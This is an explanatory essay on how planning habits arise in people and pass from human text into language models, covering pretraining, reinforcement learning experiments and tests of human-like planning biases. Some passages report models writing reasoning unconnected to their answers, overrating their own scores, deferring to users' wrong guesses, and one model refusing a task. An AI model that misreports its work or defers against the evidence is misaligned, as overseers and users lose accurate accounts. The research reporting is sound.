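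Finally, other people can supply a link in words, for example by putting up a sign in the bakery asking customers to order a week ahead. This is social learning, as Schmied would say, but the customer isn't necessarily just repeating a pattern. If the sign changes to two weeks, a customer who is planning will order earlier, while one who has only picked up the habit of ordering a week ahead won't.

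Some evidence also suggests that people imagine future steps one at a time. Researchers recording brain activity during planning tasks have detected a process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step, which Kuperwajs and colleagues think may correspond to the conscious experience of planning. These tasks involve short sequences, so the recordings don't show how someone chooses a career, but they are evidence against the idea that planning is always a story people tell about themselves.

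The argument from late rewards is therefore more convincing as an argument about where the knowledge in people's long plans comes from, though it doesn't show that they must copy the plans themselves. Nobody can save for a pension several times to see which method works best, the way they can find out how a bakery works by buying a few cakes. To know at 25 what will make them comfortable at 70, people have to rely on what others have found out.

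### What twins can and can't show

Twin studies also seem to be a problem for cultural explanations. In 2008 Naomi Friedman and colleagues reported on nearly 300 pairs of twins in Colorado, aged about 17, who had taken tests of inhibition, working memory and switching between tasks. They estimated a common factor, meaning whatever makes some people better at all of these tests, and attributed 99% of the variation in it to genetic differences.

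Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike, the reason is probably genetic. Doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of variation due to genes. For example, if scores correlate at 0.8 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, heritability is about 60%. A figure of 99% means that identical twins had almost the same level of the common factor.

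But heritability describes the differences between people in a particular population, so it doesn't measure the effect of causes that affect everyone in it equally. Suppose that in each of two towns, the same genetic differences produce a variance of 9 in test scores, and going to school raises anyone's score by 10 points. If every child in the first town goes to school, all of the variation there is genetic, so heritability is 100%. If only a random half of the children in the second town go, schooling adds a variance of 25, and heritability there is 9/34, or about 26%.

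Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna made a general version of this argument in 2022. Heritability tends to fall when a new cultural practice has reached only some people, and rises when the practice spreads to everyone, because it then stops causing differences between them. The teenagers in Colorado had all grown up in a society with universal schooling, so Friedman's result is compatible with the large gap between schooled and unschooled children in Kunene.

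This only shows that culture *could* have a large effect. To show that it does, researchers need comparisons like the one in Kunene, despite its weaknesses.

The reply also doesn't account for all of the twin study's results. Parents in Colorado presumably differ in how patient they are and how much they help their children to plan. If these differences had a large and lasting effect on general self-control, fraternal twins should have been more alike than their genes would predict, and they mostly weren't. This suggests that children don't get their general level of control mainly by copying their parents, at least within the range of families in the study. However, a child who finds it easy to concentrate may seek out books and teachers and learn more from them, and the results appear as genetic effects in twin studies.

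Parents could still pass on particular planning methods. The common factor leaves out whatever improves performance on only one kind of task, and the tests didn't ask anyone to make a plan. A teenager who learned at home to write a timetable might cook a better dinner without scoring higher on the tests.

### How much is left for culture

Looking a few steps ahead in a situation one understands seems to need less teaching than any other part of planning. The evidence is fairly strong because it comes from sources with different weaknesses. Few crows were tested, the rats' brain activity is open to interpretation, and the people playing games had been to school, but it would be surprising if all three were misleading. This evidence counts against only the broadest version of the capacity claim, since other people may still help someone to look further ahead or more reliably.

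There is also good experimental evidence that people can pass on planning methods and can influence when children use self-control, but no such evidence on how much of their everyday planning people learn from others.

The role of culture in planning years ahead is the least well tested. Culture plausibly matters here because people get little feedback on such plans, and because the European-born children of immigrants seem to inherit some of their parents' outlook on the future. But nobody has followed people long enough to separate what they copied from what they worked out themselves.

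## How planning habits pass from human text into a language model

A language model gets its first planning habits from the text used in pretraining. Later training then strengthens some of them and weakens others.

### Prediction as imitation

At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model to make the token that the writer really used more probable. The number that training tries to reduce is called the loss:

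loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns it given all the earlier tokens. Suppose a cook wrote, "Dinner is at eight and the rice takes twenty minutes, so put it on at 7:40." If the model gives "7:40" a probability of 0.8, this adds 0.22 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. A model that can work out the time from the earlier part of the sentence therefore has a lower loss than one that has only learned that people writing about dinner often mention times.

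Training of this kind is imitation, because the model does best by continuing each text as its writer did, so it learns the whole mix of what writers do, not just the best of it. If 70% of people writing about a dinner party go straight to the recipes and 30% draw up a timetable first, the loss is lowest when the model gives recipes a probability of 0.7 and timetables 0.3. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a simple planning task, in which a model learns routes through a network from examples. The best-fitting model takes each next step exactly as often as the examples did, given the current position and the destination.

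Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that copying text can teach a model to plan, even though planning requires knowing what causes what. Simple word statistics are enough to predict "morning" after "Good", but a model predicts a great variety of text better if it learns about the world that the text describes, including causes and effects. Words also contain discoveries that hardly anyone could make alone, such as the counting numbers, which most children learn easily. Planning words such as "deadline" and "backup" are probably also hard to invent but easy to learn.

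Language contains clues about how to plan even unfamiliar tasks. Colas and colleagues give the example of an instruction to "fry the gharble." Nobody knows what a gharble is, but frying one probably involves washing or cutting it, heating some oil and finding a pan.

### Preparing later words

The model produces one token at a time, but training adds up the loss over a whole passage. Training therefore favours early calculations that make later tokens easier to predict, as well as those that help predict the next one.

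In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an example of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end the line. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

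This seems to be planning, if only a little, because the model had a suitable ending ready and chose the earlier words to lead to it. But the plan covered just one line of verse. *ParaScopes* tried to decode from a model's internal activity what it was about to write, and found moderate evidence that the model prepares for the coming paragraph. Most of the information about that paragraph appeared only when it was about to start, and the paper found little sign of a plan for the whole document.

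None of this is deliberate planning in explicit steps. For longer plans, a model usually writes the steps down and then continues from what it has written, much as people work from a list. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after pretraining, so the poem doesn't show that prediction alone teaches a model to plan ahead.

### What text leaves out

Text contains a lot of planning, including itineraries and other finished plans, advice on how to plan, and stories about people preparing for something. But writers tend to leave out their false starts. A cook who ruins two soufflés before getting the timing right publishes only the right timing, and a mathematician publishes the proof without the failed attempts.

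In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from two large collections of mathematical web text. They found that writers rarely checked a result or gave up on an approach partway through. A model trained on such text should learn more about what a good plan looks like than about how to recover from a bad one.

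A child learns from advice and its results as well as from finished plans. A father who sees that his daughter is stuck on the sky in a jigsaw can suggest sorting the blue pieces by shade, and she soon finds out whether that helps. Colas and colleagues note that a learner with a body can test what others say in this way. Without such tests, a learner may inherit other people's mistakes, as astronomers did for centuries when they put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In pretraining, nobody adapts the text to the model's difficulties, and the text shows whether a plan worked only if the writer mentions it. If the text contains a cooking schedule that would burn the dinner, the model still minimizes its loss by predicting that schedule.

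Colas and colleagues point out that school grades and salaries also reward people for progress on projects that may take decades, and that adults encourage children to think far ahead by asking what they want to be when they grow up. Pretraining text can describe all of this, but a model isn't rewarded for carrying out a plan until later training.

Lupyan and colleagues think that people, like models, owe much of their intelligence to the ideas stored in language, and less to individual brainpower than we tend to assume. But they acknowledge that models learn from vastly more language than any person does. The extra language may partly make up for the lack of a teacher, since thousands of accounts of moving house will cover many of the things that can go wrong.

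### Four habits in a number game

The habits a model has copied can strongly affect what it learns later. Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a small bonus for using the right format. Both models did badly at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

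Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already used habits that Llama lacked. They looked for four such habits, which might appear in the puzzle above as follows.

| Habit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result | "8 × 4 is 32, which matches the target." |
| Backtracking | Abandoning an approach that is failing | "30 + 25 is already 55, so I'll try subtracting instead." |
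| Subgoal setting | Splitting the problem into parts | "First I'll try to make 8." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to get 8 from the other numbers." |

Another language model counted these habits in the answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed all four much more often than Llama. Its scores then rose as verification and backtracking became more common. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of 3 billion generally showed more of the habits, but still seldom backtracked.

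Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits made the difference. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles using particular habits, and trained Llama on 1,000 of these before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Some sets used all four habits, while others used backtracking alone or with one other habit. After priming with backtracking, Llama improved much more than it had without priming, and could match or exceed Qwen.

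Reinforcement learning also changed which habits the primed models used. In models that had learned all four, backtracking and verification became more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted in models that had learned only that habit and backtracking. The training therefore selected among copied methods by their results, as people do in selective social learning.

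Gandhi and colleagues tested whether priming helped Llama only by teaching it to write longer answers, which give a model more room to calculate. They primed it with solutions whose reasoning was either empty or replaced with meaningless filler of the same length. Llama then solved only 30–35% of the puzzles, about the same as without priming. Empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped trying out the four habits.

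Priming Llama worked just as well with examples that used the habits but reached wrong answers. Llama copied a way of working whether or not it had helped, much like the infants who copied an adult's pointless tap on a box.

Because Claude's examples were all about Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues also tested what a model could pick up from more general text. They made two sets of mathematical web text, one from pages that showed the habits and one from pages with little sign of them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. The copy trained on the set rich in habits ended up about as good as the smaller Qwen model, while the copy trained on the control set improved little.

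Nobody could run this experiment on people, because it requires giving identical copies of a learner different things to read and then the same practice. It is good evidence that habits in a model's training text can become the model's own habits and affect how much it learns from practice. But it is less direct evidence about human writing. The larger Qwen model was instructed to make sure the habits appeared when it rewrote the pages rich in them. Claude and Qwen had both learned from human text, but neither the priming examples nor the rewritten pages came straight from people.

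The experiment also used only small models and one game, Countdown. Backtracking works well in Countdown because a wrong attempt wastes almost nothing, unlike a wrong attempt at cooking a dinner or building a bridge. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

Counting habits in a model's writing can also be misleading. At first, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it often tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still checking, in a sense, but no longer wrote the checks out. A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer isn't enough to prevent this.

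### What rewards do to a copied habit

Reinforcement learning starts with the habits a model already has and changes how often it uses them. Developers often include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly so that it doesn't lose other abilities in the pursuit of reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. The number β sets how much each bit of movement costs. The best solution to this trade-off has a simple form. If r(y) is the reward for a response y, then

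new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

To see where this comes from, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from plan B to plan A. The average reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B). The penalty changes in proportion to β × [log(new(A)/old(A)) − log(new(B)/old(B))]. At the best solution, no such move can improve the total, so these two changes must be equal. Rearranging gives

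new(A)/new(B) = old(A)/old(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose a model that has to organise a dinner is 90 times more likely to improvise than to write a timetable. If the timetable earns 1 point more and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of writing a timetable rather than improvising by exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148. The timetable is then about 148/90, or 1.65, times as likely as improvising. The result depends heavily on β, as the table shows for a model that always either improvises or writes a timetable.

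| β | Timetable compared with improvising | Share of dinners with a timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.011 times as likely | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.03 times as likely | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 times as likely | 7.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.65 times as likely | 62% |
| 0.1 | 245 times as likely | 99.6% |

A rare habit can therefore become the usual one, but a plan with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. In practice, a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no plan is strictly impossible. But a plan that depends on twenty unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, has an overall probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so the model will almost certainly never produce it by chance.

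Wang and colleagues prove a closely related result for their routes, with the chance that a step belongs to a valid route replacing the reward. In their view, the penalty stops a model from abandoning good routes that it uses less often, but also makes a poor starting habit harder to change.

The formula describes the best solution, but training may never reach it because the model learns only from its own attempts. Gandhi and colleagues set the penalty at just 0.001, so according to the formula, a plan that earns one extra point should become the model's usual choice, almost regardless of how rare it was at first. Yet Llama improved little without priming, presumably because it produced the useful habits too rarely for training to reward them much.

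*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem for GRPO, a widely used training method. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.65 and the failures score −0.38 each, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where it most needs a new approach.

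### New strategies or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model strategies that the base model (the model before this training) didn't have. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues argued that it mostly doesn't. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but with many attempts, base models caught up and sometimes did better. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 2% to 60%, the model becomes much more useful, but the base model could already find the solution.

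In the same year, Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* that much longer training helped models solve problems that the base model failed no matter how many times it tried. Part of their method was to periodically reset the starting model to a recent version, so that the penalty applied to movement away from that version instead of the original. Each reset lets the factor in the formula apply again. In the dinner example with β at 0.2, a second full round would make the timetable about 245 times as likely as improvising, up from 1.65 times after the first.

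In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated which of a trained model's choices account for its better results. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% on the first attempt, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but the combination solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain from training.

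The trained model nearly always started with the word "Alright". Making the base model start that way recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from later choices, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce that part of the gain with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". It seems to matter when a model stops to reconsider, as well as whether it does.

They also tried "sharpening" the base model, making its most likely responses even more likely. This helped with easier mathematics problems, but on the competition problems it was no better than always picking the most likely token. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the base model's likely responses likelier. But the base model still generated 96% of the tokens in the combined answers, which were nearly twice as long as its usual ones. It could evidently carry out better approaches once a few words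 had started it on them. The young children were similarly able to prepare their responses as soon as adults told them to.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also made little difference to which problems models could solve at all when Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of mathematics problems the models solved within 256 attempts fell by 0.5 percentage points. A different method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. This resembles the scaffolding a good tutor gives a child. But because the solutions came from another model, the improvement isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find new strategies unaided.

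Wang and colleagues explain how a model might learn to plan from examples and then from its own attempts. Suppose a model learns to find its way around a town by copying example routes. If nine in ten routes to the station turn left at the church, the model will turn left there nine times in ten. If no route to the station passes the market, its training doesn't show it which way to go from there. During reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and occasionally ends up at the market. If it reaches the station from there, the reward makes it more likely to take the same turn next time. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for a correct route, 0 for a wrong one and no penalty, this is the same as imitation training on the correct routes the model has just found, so exploration gives it new examples to copy.

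In a test with a tiny model and a network of 100 places, reinforcement learning made the model better at finding routes between pairs of places it hadn't trained on, whereas more training on the original examples made it worse. But without a penalty, reinforcement learning gradually reduced the variety of routes the model used, even after it got every training problem right, until it used only one route for each pair. Eventually its performance on new pairs also declined.

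A similar loss of variety could explain why trained models do comparatively badly when they have many attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Wang and colleagues found that another method, Q-learning, kept more variety if the model got feedback on each step as well as on the result. However, developers rarely use Q-learning for language models, and reliable feedback on each step isn't available for many real plans.

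Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new strategy, since a plan can be new even if every step in it is familiar. Short runs of reinforcement learning seem mainly to make models use existing methods more often and at better moments. Longer training, or a few examples from outside, can extend the range of problems they can solve. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are poor evidence about the limits of the leading models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, point out that AI is now rapidly solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics. Models could not have copied these solutions from any existing text.

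### Planning experiments better than experts

A model that learns only by copying people can plan better than the typical person. For example, take a ten-step plan where 80% of writers get any given step right. If their mistakes are independent, only about 11% of writers will get all ten steps right. A model that has learned how often writers make each choice, and always picks the most common one, will get them all right. Reinforcement learning can add to this advantage because it rewards results, whether or not the plan resembles what a person would do.

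In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with experts at planning experiments. They created eight AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model chose an experiment, studied the result and then chose the next one. Each experiment used part of a limited budget, so the model had to plan by considering what it was likely to learn from each one. A separate coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so the test didn't depend on the model's programming skill.

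Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two for each problem, and paid them to study the field first. The recruits had the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one AI chip, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

The main measure compared how much computing time the best expert and a model needed to reach the same result. If the best expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model would score 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So it was probably better than the best experts in this test, but it is unclear by how much. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gave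 almost the same score.

By this measure, the leading models' efficiency, or how quickly they find good results, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has improved more steadily, doubling about every fifteen months since 2023.

This is strong evidence that models that start by learning from human text can exceed human skill. But the test doesn't show how much Opus 5.5 learned from text and how much it learned in later training. It also used problems that were given to the model and had quick feedback, where reinforcement learning should help most.

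Models seem to be worse at choosing what to work on. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen et al., 2026) found that strong models had reasonable research ideas, but a narrower range of them than people. The narrower range could be another sign that training reduces variety, though human text might also record too little of how researchers choose their questions.

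In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement for human researchers is 77%. But a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Finding out who was right would require doing the research, and it can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking, so reinforcement learning has little feedback to learn from until then.

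## Which human planning habits and errors models show

A model may make the same planning mistake as a person without having copied it. Suppose each plans a meal of rice and four other dishes but leaves out the step of cooking the rice. The model may have learned this mistake from stories in which cooks forget the rice, or it may have failed to keep track of a long list, as any planner with limited attention might.

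### How to tell whether a model copied a mistake

An inherited habit is a way of planning that a model learned from human text. A mistake probably counts as inherited if the model errs in the same direction as people, if the mistake changes when the training text changes, and if neither the model's design nor its later training explains it better.

Few researchers can test whether changing a model's training text changes its planning mistakes, because training a large model from scratch is very expensive. Gandhi and colleagues came close to this for useful habits, such as backtracking, by training copies of one model on different texts. Researchers who study planning mistakes have mostly had to compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once.

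In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI agents (models that work through tasks in many steps, using tools) to keep working for a set time. People tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to do something similar, though there may be a simpler explanation. When given the shortest time for a task, it ran over in 79% of cases, with a median of 1.8 times the time requested. When given the longest, it stopped early in 89% of cases, with a median of 0.3 times the time requested.

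But when the researchers asked Fable to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long. It mostly took as long as the task needed, which was more time than the short requests specified and less than the long ones did. This explains the pattern without assuming a human habit.

### Estimating how long a task will take

The best-known human planning mistake is the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long one's own tasks will take. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. People underestimated the time needed for their own work but not for other people's. A model that had copied this mistake would take longer on its own tasks than it predicted.

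The leading models mostly overestimate how long their tasks will take, the opposite of the usual human error. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 tasks, such as debugging code or summarising a text, and asked each model beforehand how many seconds it would take. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times too long for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for its older GPT-4o. Both often forecast about as long as a person would need.

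According to the paper's summary, models generally overestimate how long their tasks will take by a factor of 4 to 7, but two small open models underestimated it. The median forecast was 0.55 times the real duration for Olmo 3 7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, and neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with how long its tasks took.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models on 222 longer tasks, including programming, office work and research. Each model forecast its time in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

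| Model | Median forecast | Median time taken | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3 |

All three models had the same median forecast, so the fastest one overestimated most. They did give longer forecasts for longer tasks. The researchers fitted a line of the form

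log(forecast) = α + β × log(time taken)

where β would be 1 if forecasts grew in proportion to the time taken. It was 0.89 for Fable and Sol, so a task that took them ten times as long typically got a forecast 10^0.89, or about 7.8, times as long. For Astra it was 1.12, or about 13 times as long.

Older models' forecasts varied much less with the task. In a preliminary study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programming jobs. Opus looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too long.

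The models' design partly explains why their time forecasts are inaccurate. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer. A model can't tell from its prompt which of these applies. But this doesn't explain why the leading models' forecasts are usually too long.

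Models' forecasts of their own working time may be too long because models start from how long people take. Human text is full of remarks such as "it took me all weekend", and until recently contained almost nothing about how long a language model takes. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take them and how long it would take a skilled professional. Claude Fable 5 estimated that the professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. On short tasks, neither model forecast that it would be faster than a person.

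These answers would make sense if the models adjusted human durations downwards, but not by enough. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models may instead have learned from timestamps on tool use in their training data, or may rely on assumptions about how fast they generate text. Their experiments can't distinguish between the three explanations.

Models may also judge how long a task will take by how hard it sounds. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs of tasks in which the task labelled harder took a model less time. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only 2 of the 11, which is worse than guessing. For people, difficulty is a sensible guide to how long a task takes, so GPT-5 may have applied a human rule of thumb where it doesn't work. But 11 pairs is a small sample, and the other three models scored close to chance.

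Models that overestimate how long their own work will take may still have inherited human optimism. Suppose a programmer says a job will take an hour, and it takes two. A model that copies the programmer's forecast and finishes in ten minutes has overestimated sixfold, even though it also copied the programmer's optimism. Models could instead have learned human durations without the optimism, since text records how long many things really took, and people aren't especially optimistic about other people's work. To find out whether models have inherited the planning fallacy, researchers would have to compare models' forecasts of how long people will take with how long people really take.

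A related human error is overrating one's own work. In the preliminary studies, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points. Sol also overrated itself, but the newer Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Human text probably changed little between the two versions of Opus, so later training more likely explains the reversal. The researchers also asked the question differently the second time, which could have contributed.

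### Sticking with a failing plan

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. For example, a cook who has stirred a sauce for an hour may keep stirring long after it is clear that the sauce won't thicken. Text contains many examples of the effect and a lot of advice against it.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini an investment exercise that the psychologist Barry Staw devised in the 1970s. The model played a company executive who puts $10 million into one of two divisions, learns how that division has done over five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two. People in Staw's experiment were most likely to put more money into a division if it was failing and they had chosen it themselves.

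The model did the reverse. It gave an average of $4.65 million to a failing division it had chosen, compared with $14.41 million to a successful one. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had chosen the failing division. When advising another executive, it endorsed none of 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, also found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Mentioning past spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a project, but it changed the model's answers by less than 2 points in all twelve versions of the test, which included textbook and invented stories. However, the test was easy, because the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective.

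The evidence on whether models show the sunk cost fallacy is mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 tests by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. But 2026 tests on eight models, which Bose cites, found only weak or negligible effects.

Some prompts do lead models to make the human error of sticking with a failing investment. When Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini decide together as equals, the pair did this in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one copy was in charge and the other only advised. In another version, the model played a vice president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college. It put an average of 69% of the money into that division.

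The vice president's story is weak evidence that the model itself has the habit. The stock options give the character a selfish reason to back the division, and a model asked to play someone desperate may write what a desperate person would do. The behavior of the pairs of equals is harder to explain this way, because nobody gave them such a story.

Bose found a clearer case of acting. In a classic experiment by Solomon Asch, people judge which of several lines matches another after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. They go along with the group about a third of the time. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when given an equivalent task with no explanation. It gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time when told that the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, sometimes after stating the right answer. Two Llama models almost never went along with the group either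 way, unless the prompt also gave them an agreeable personality.

gpt-oss-120B got this behaviour from human text in the sense that text describes Asch's experiment and its results, but a model can reproduce a behaviour it has read about without having acquired the tendency behind it. A test that resembles a famous experiment may therefore measure what a model has read about people instead of how it behaves in other situations. The model may also have treated the word "conformity" in the prompt as an instruction.

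### Dead ends and first impressions

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a less recognisable test. They wrote small collections of fictional documents and had models search them to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of an invented event had founded. In one experiment, the model's record began with ten searches that followed a false trail or, in a comparison condition, ten equally long searches through irrelevant documents.

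The false trail made eight of the nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. For seven, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The switching rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next fell much further, from 87% after the irrelevant searches to 23.5% after the false trail. The ninth model, MiniMax M2.5, was unaffected.

This looks like the sunk-cost effect, but describing the earlier work as another assistant's rather than the model's own made no detectable difference. In Staw's experiment, by contrast, people stuck most to a failing choice when they had made it themselves. A simpler explanation is that models learn to continue text, and after ten searches along one line, the most likely continuation is an eleventh. Xiao and Yu didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the persistence comes from learning to predict text, and would appear even if no human writer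 had ever shown the sunk-cost effect.

Models also give too much weight to what comes first. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of search results contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points. Missing responses made the result for the tenth unclear. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full, the order had a detectable effect on only one model.

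People are also prone to such order effects, but this version of the test gave models little chance to do better. The models could use their tools only three times, enough to search once and open two documents. A model that opened one document on each side would have had little reason to prefer either answer. Several models often declined to choose.

The models differed more in how they responded to a user's mistaken guess. Xiao and Yu added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. This reduced the accuracy of six of the nine models they could compare by 15 to 44 points. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

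The six models failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller relative Luna tended to run searches that turned up less of the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next often found such evidence but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but still seemed to adopt the user's answer 45% of the time. Telling models to look for evidence against their leading answer made Qwen3-Next 23 points more accurate, but made MiniMax M2.5 about 10 points less accurate, even though MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often.

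This behaviour resembles confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what they already believe. But when models had to state their own guess before searching, it had smaller and less consistent effects. That suggests they were deferring to the user more than sticking to an idea. Bose cites other research that attributes such deference to preference training, in which models learn to give answers that people like. If so, this later training explains the mistake better than inheritance from humans does.

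### Choosing what to aim for

Most of these tests give the model a goal, but planning also involves choosing goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people choose goals in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed which ingredients to add and in what order. Some recipes had two ingredients and others four, and solving some potions gave clues to others. Nobody told players which potions to make or paid them for learning recipes. The game ended with a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones.

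The 175 human players varied a lot, but they typically worked out several recipes and then practised them in rotation. They got 40% of their attempts right during the game and 64% on the surprise test, excluding the new potions.

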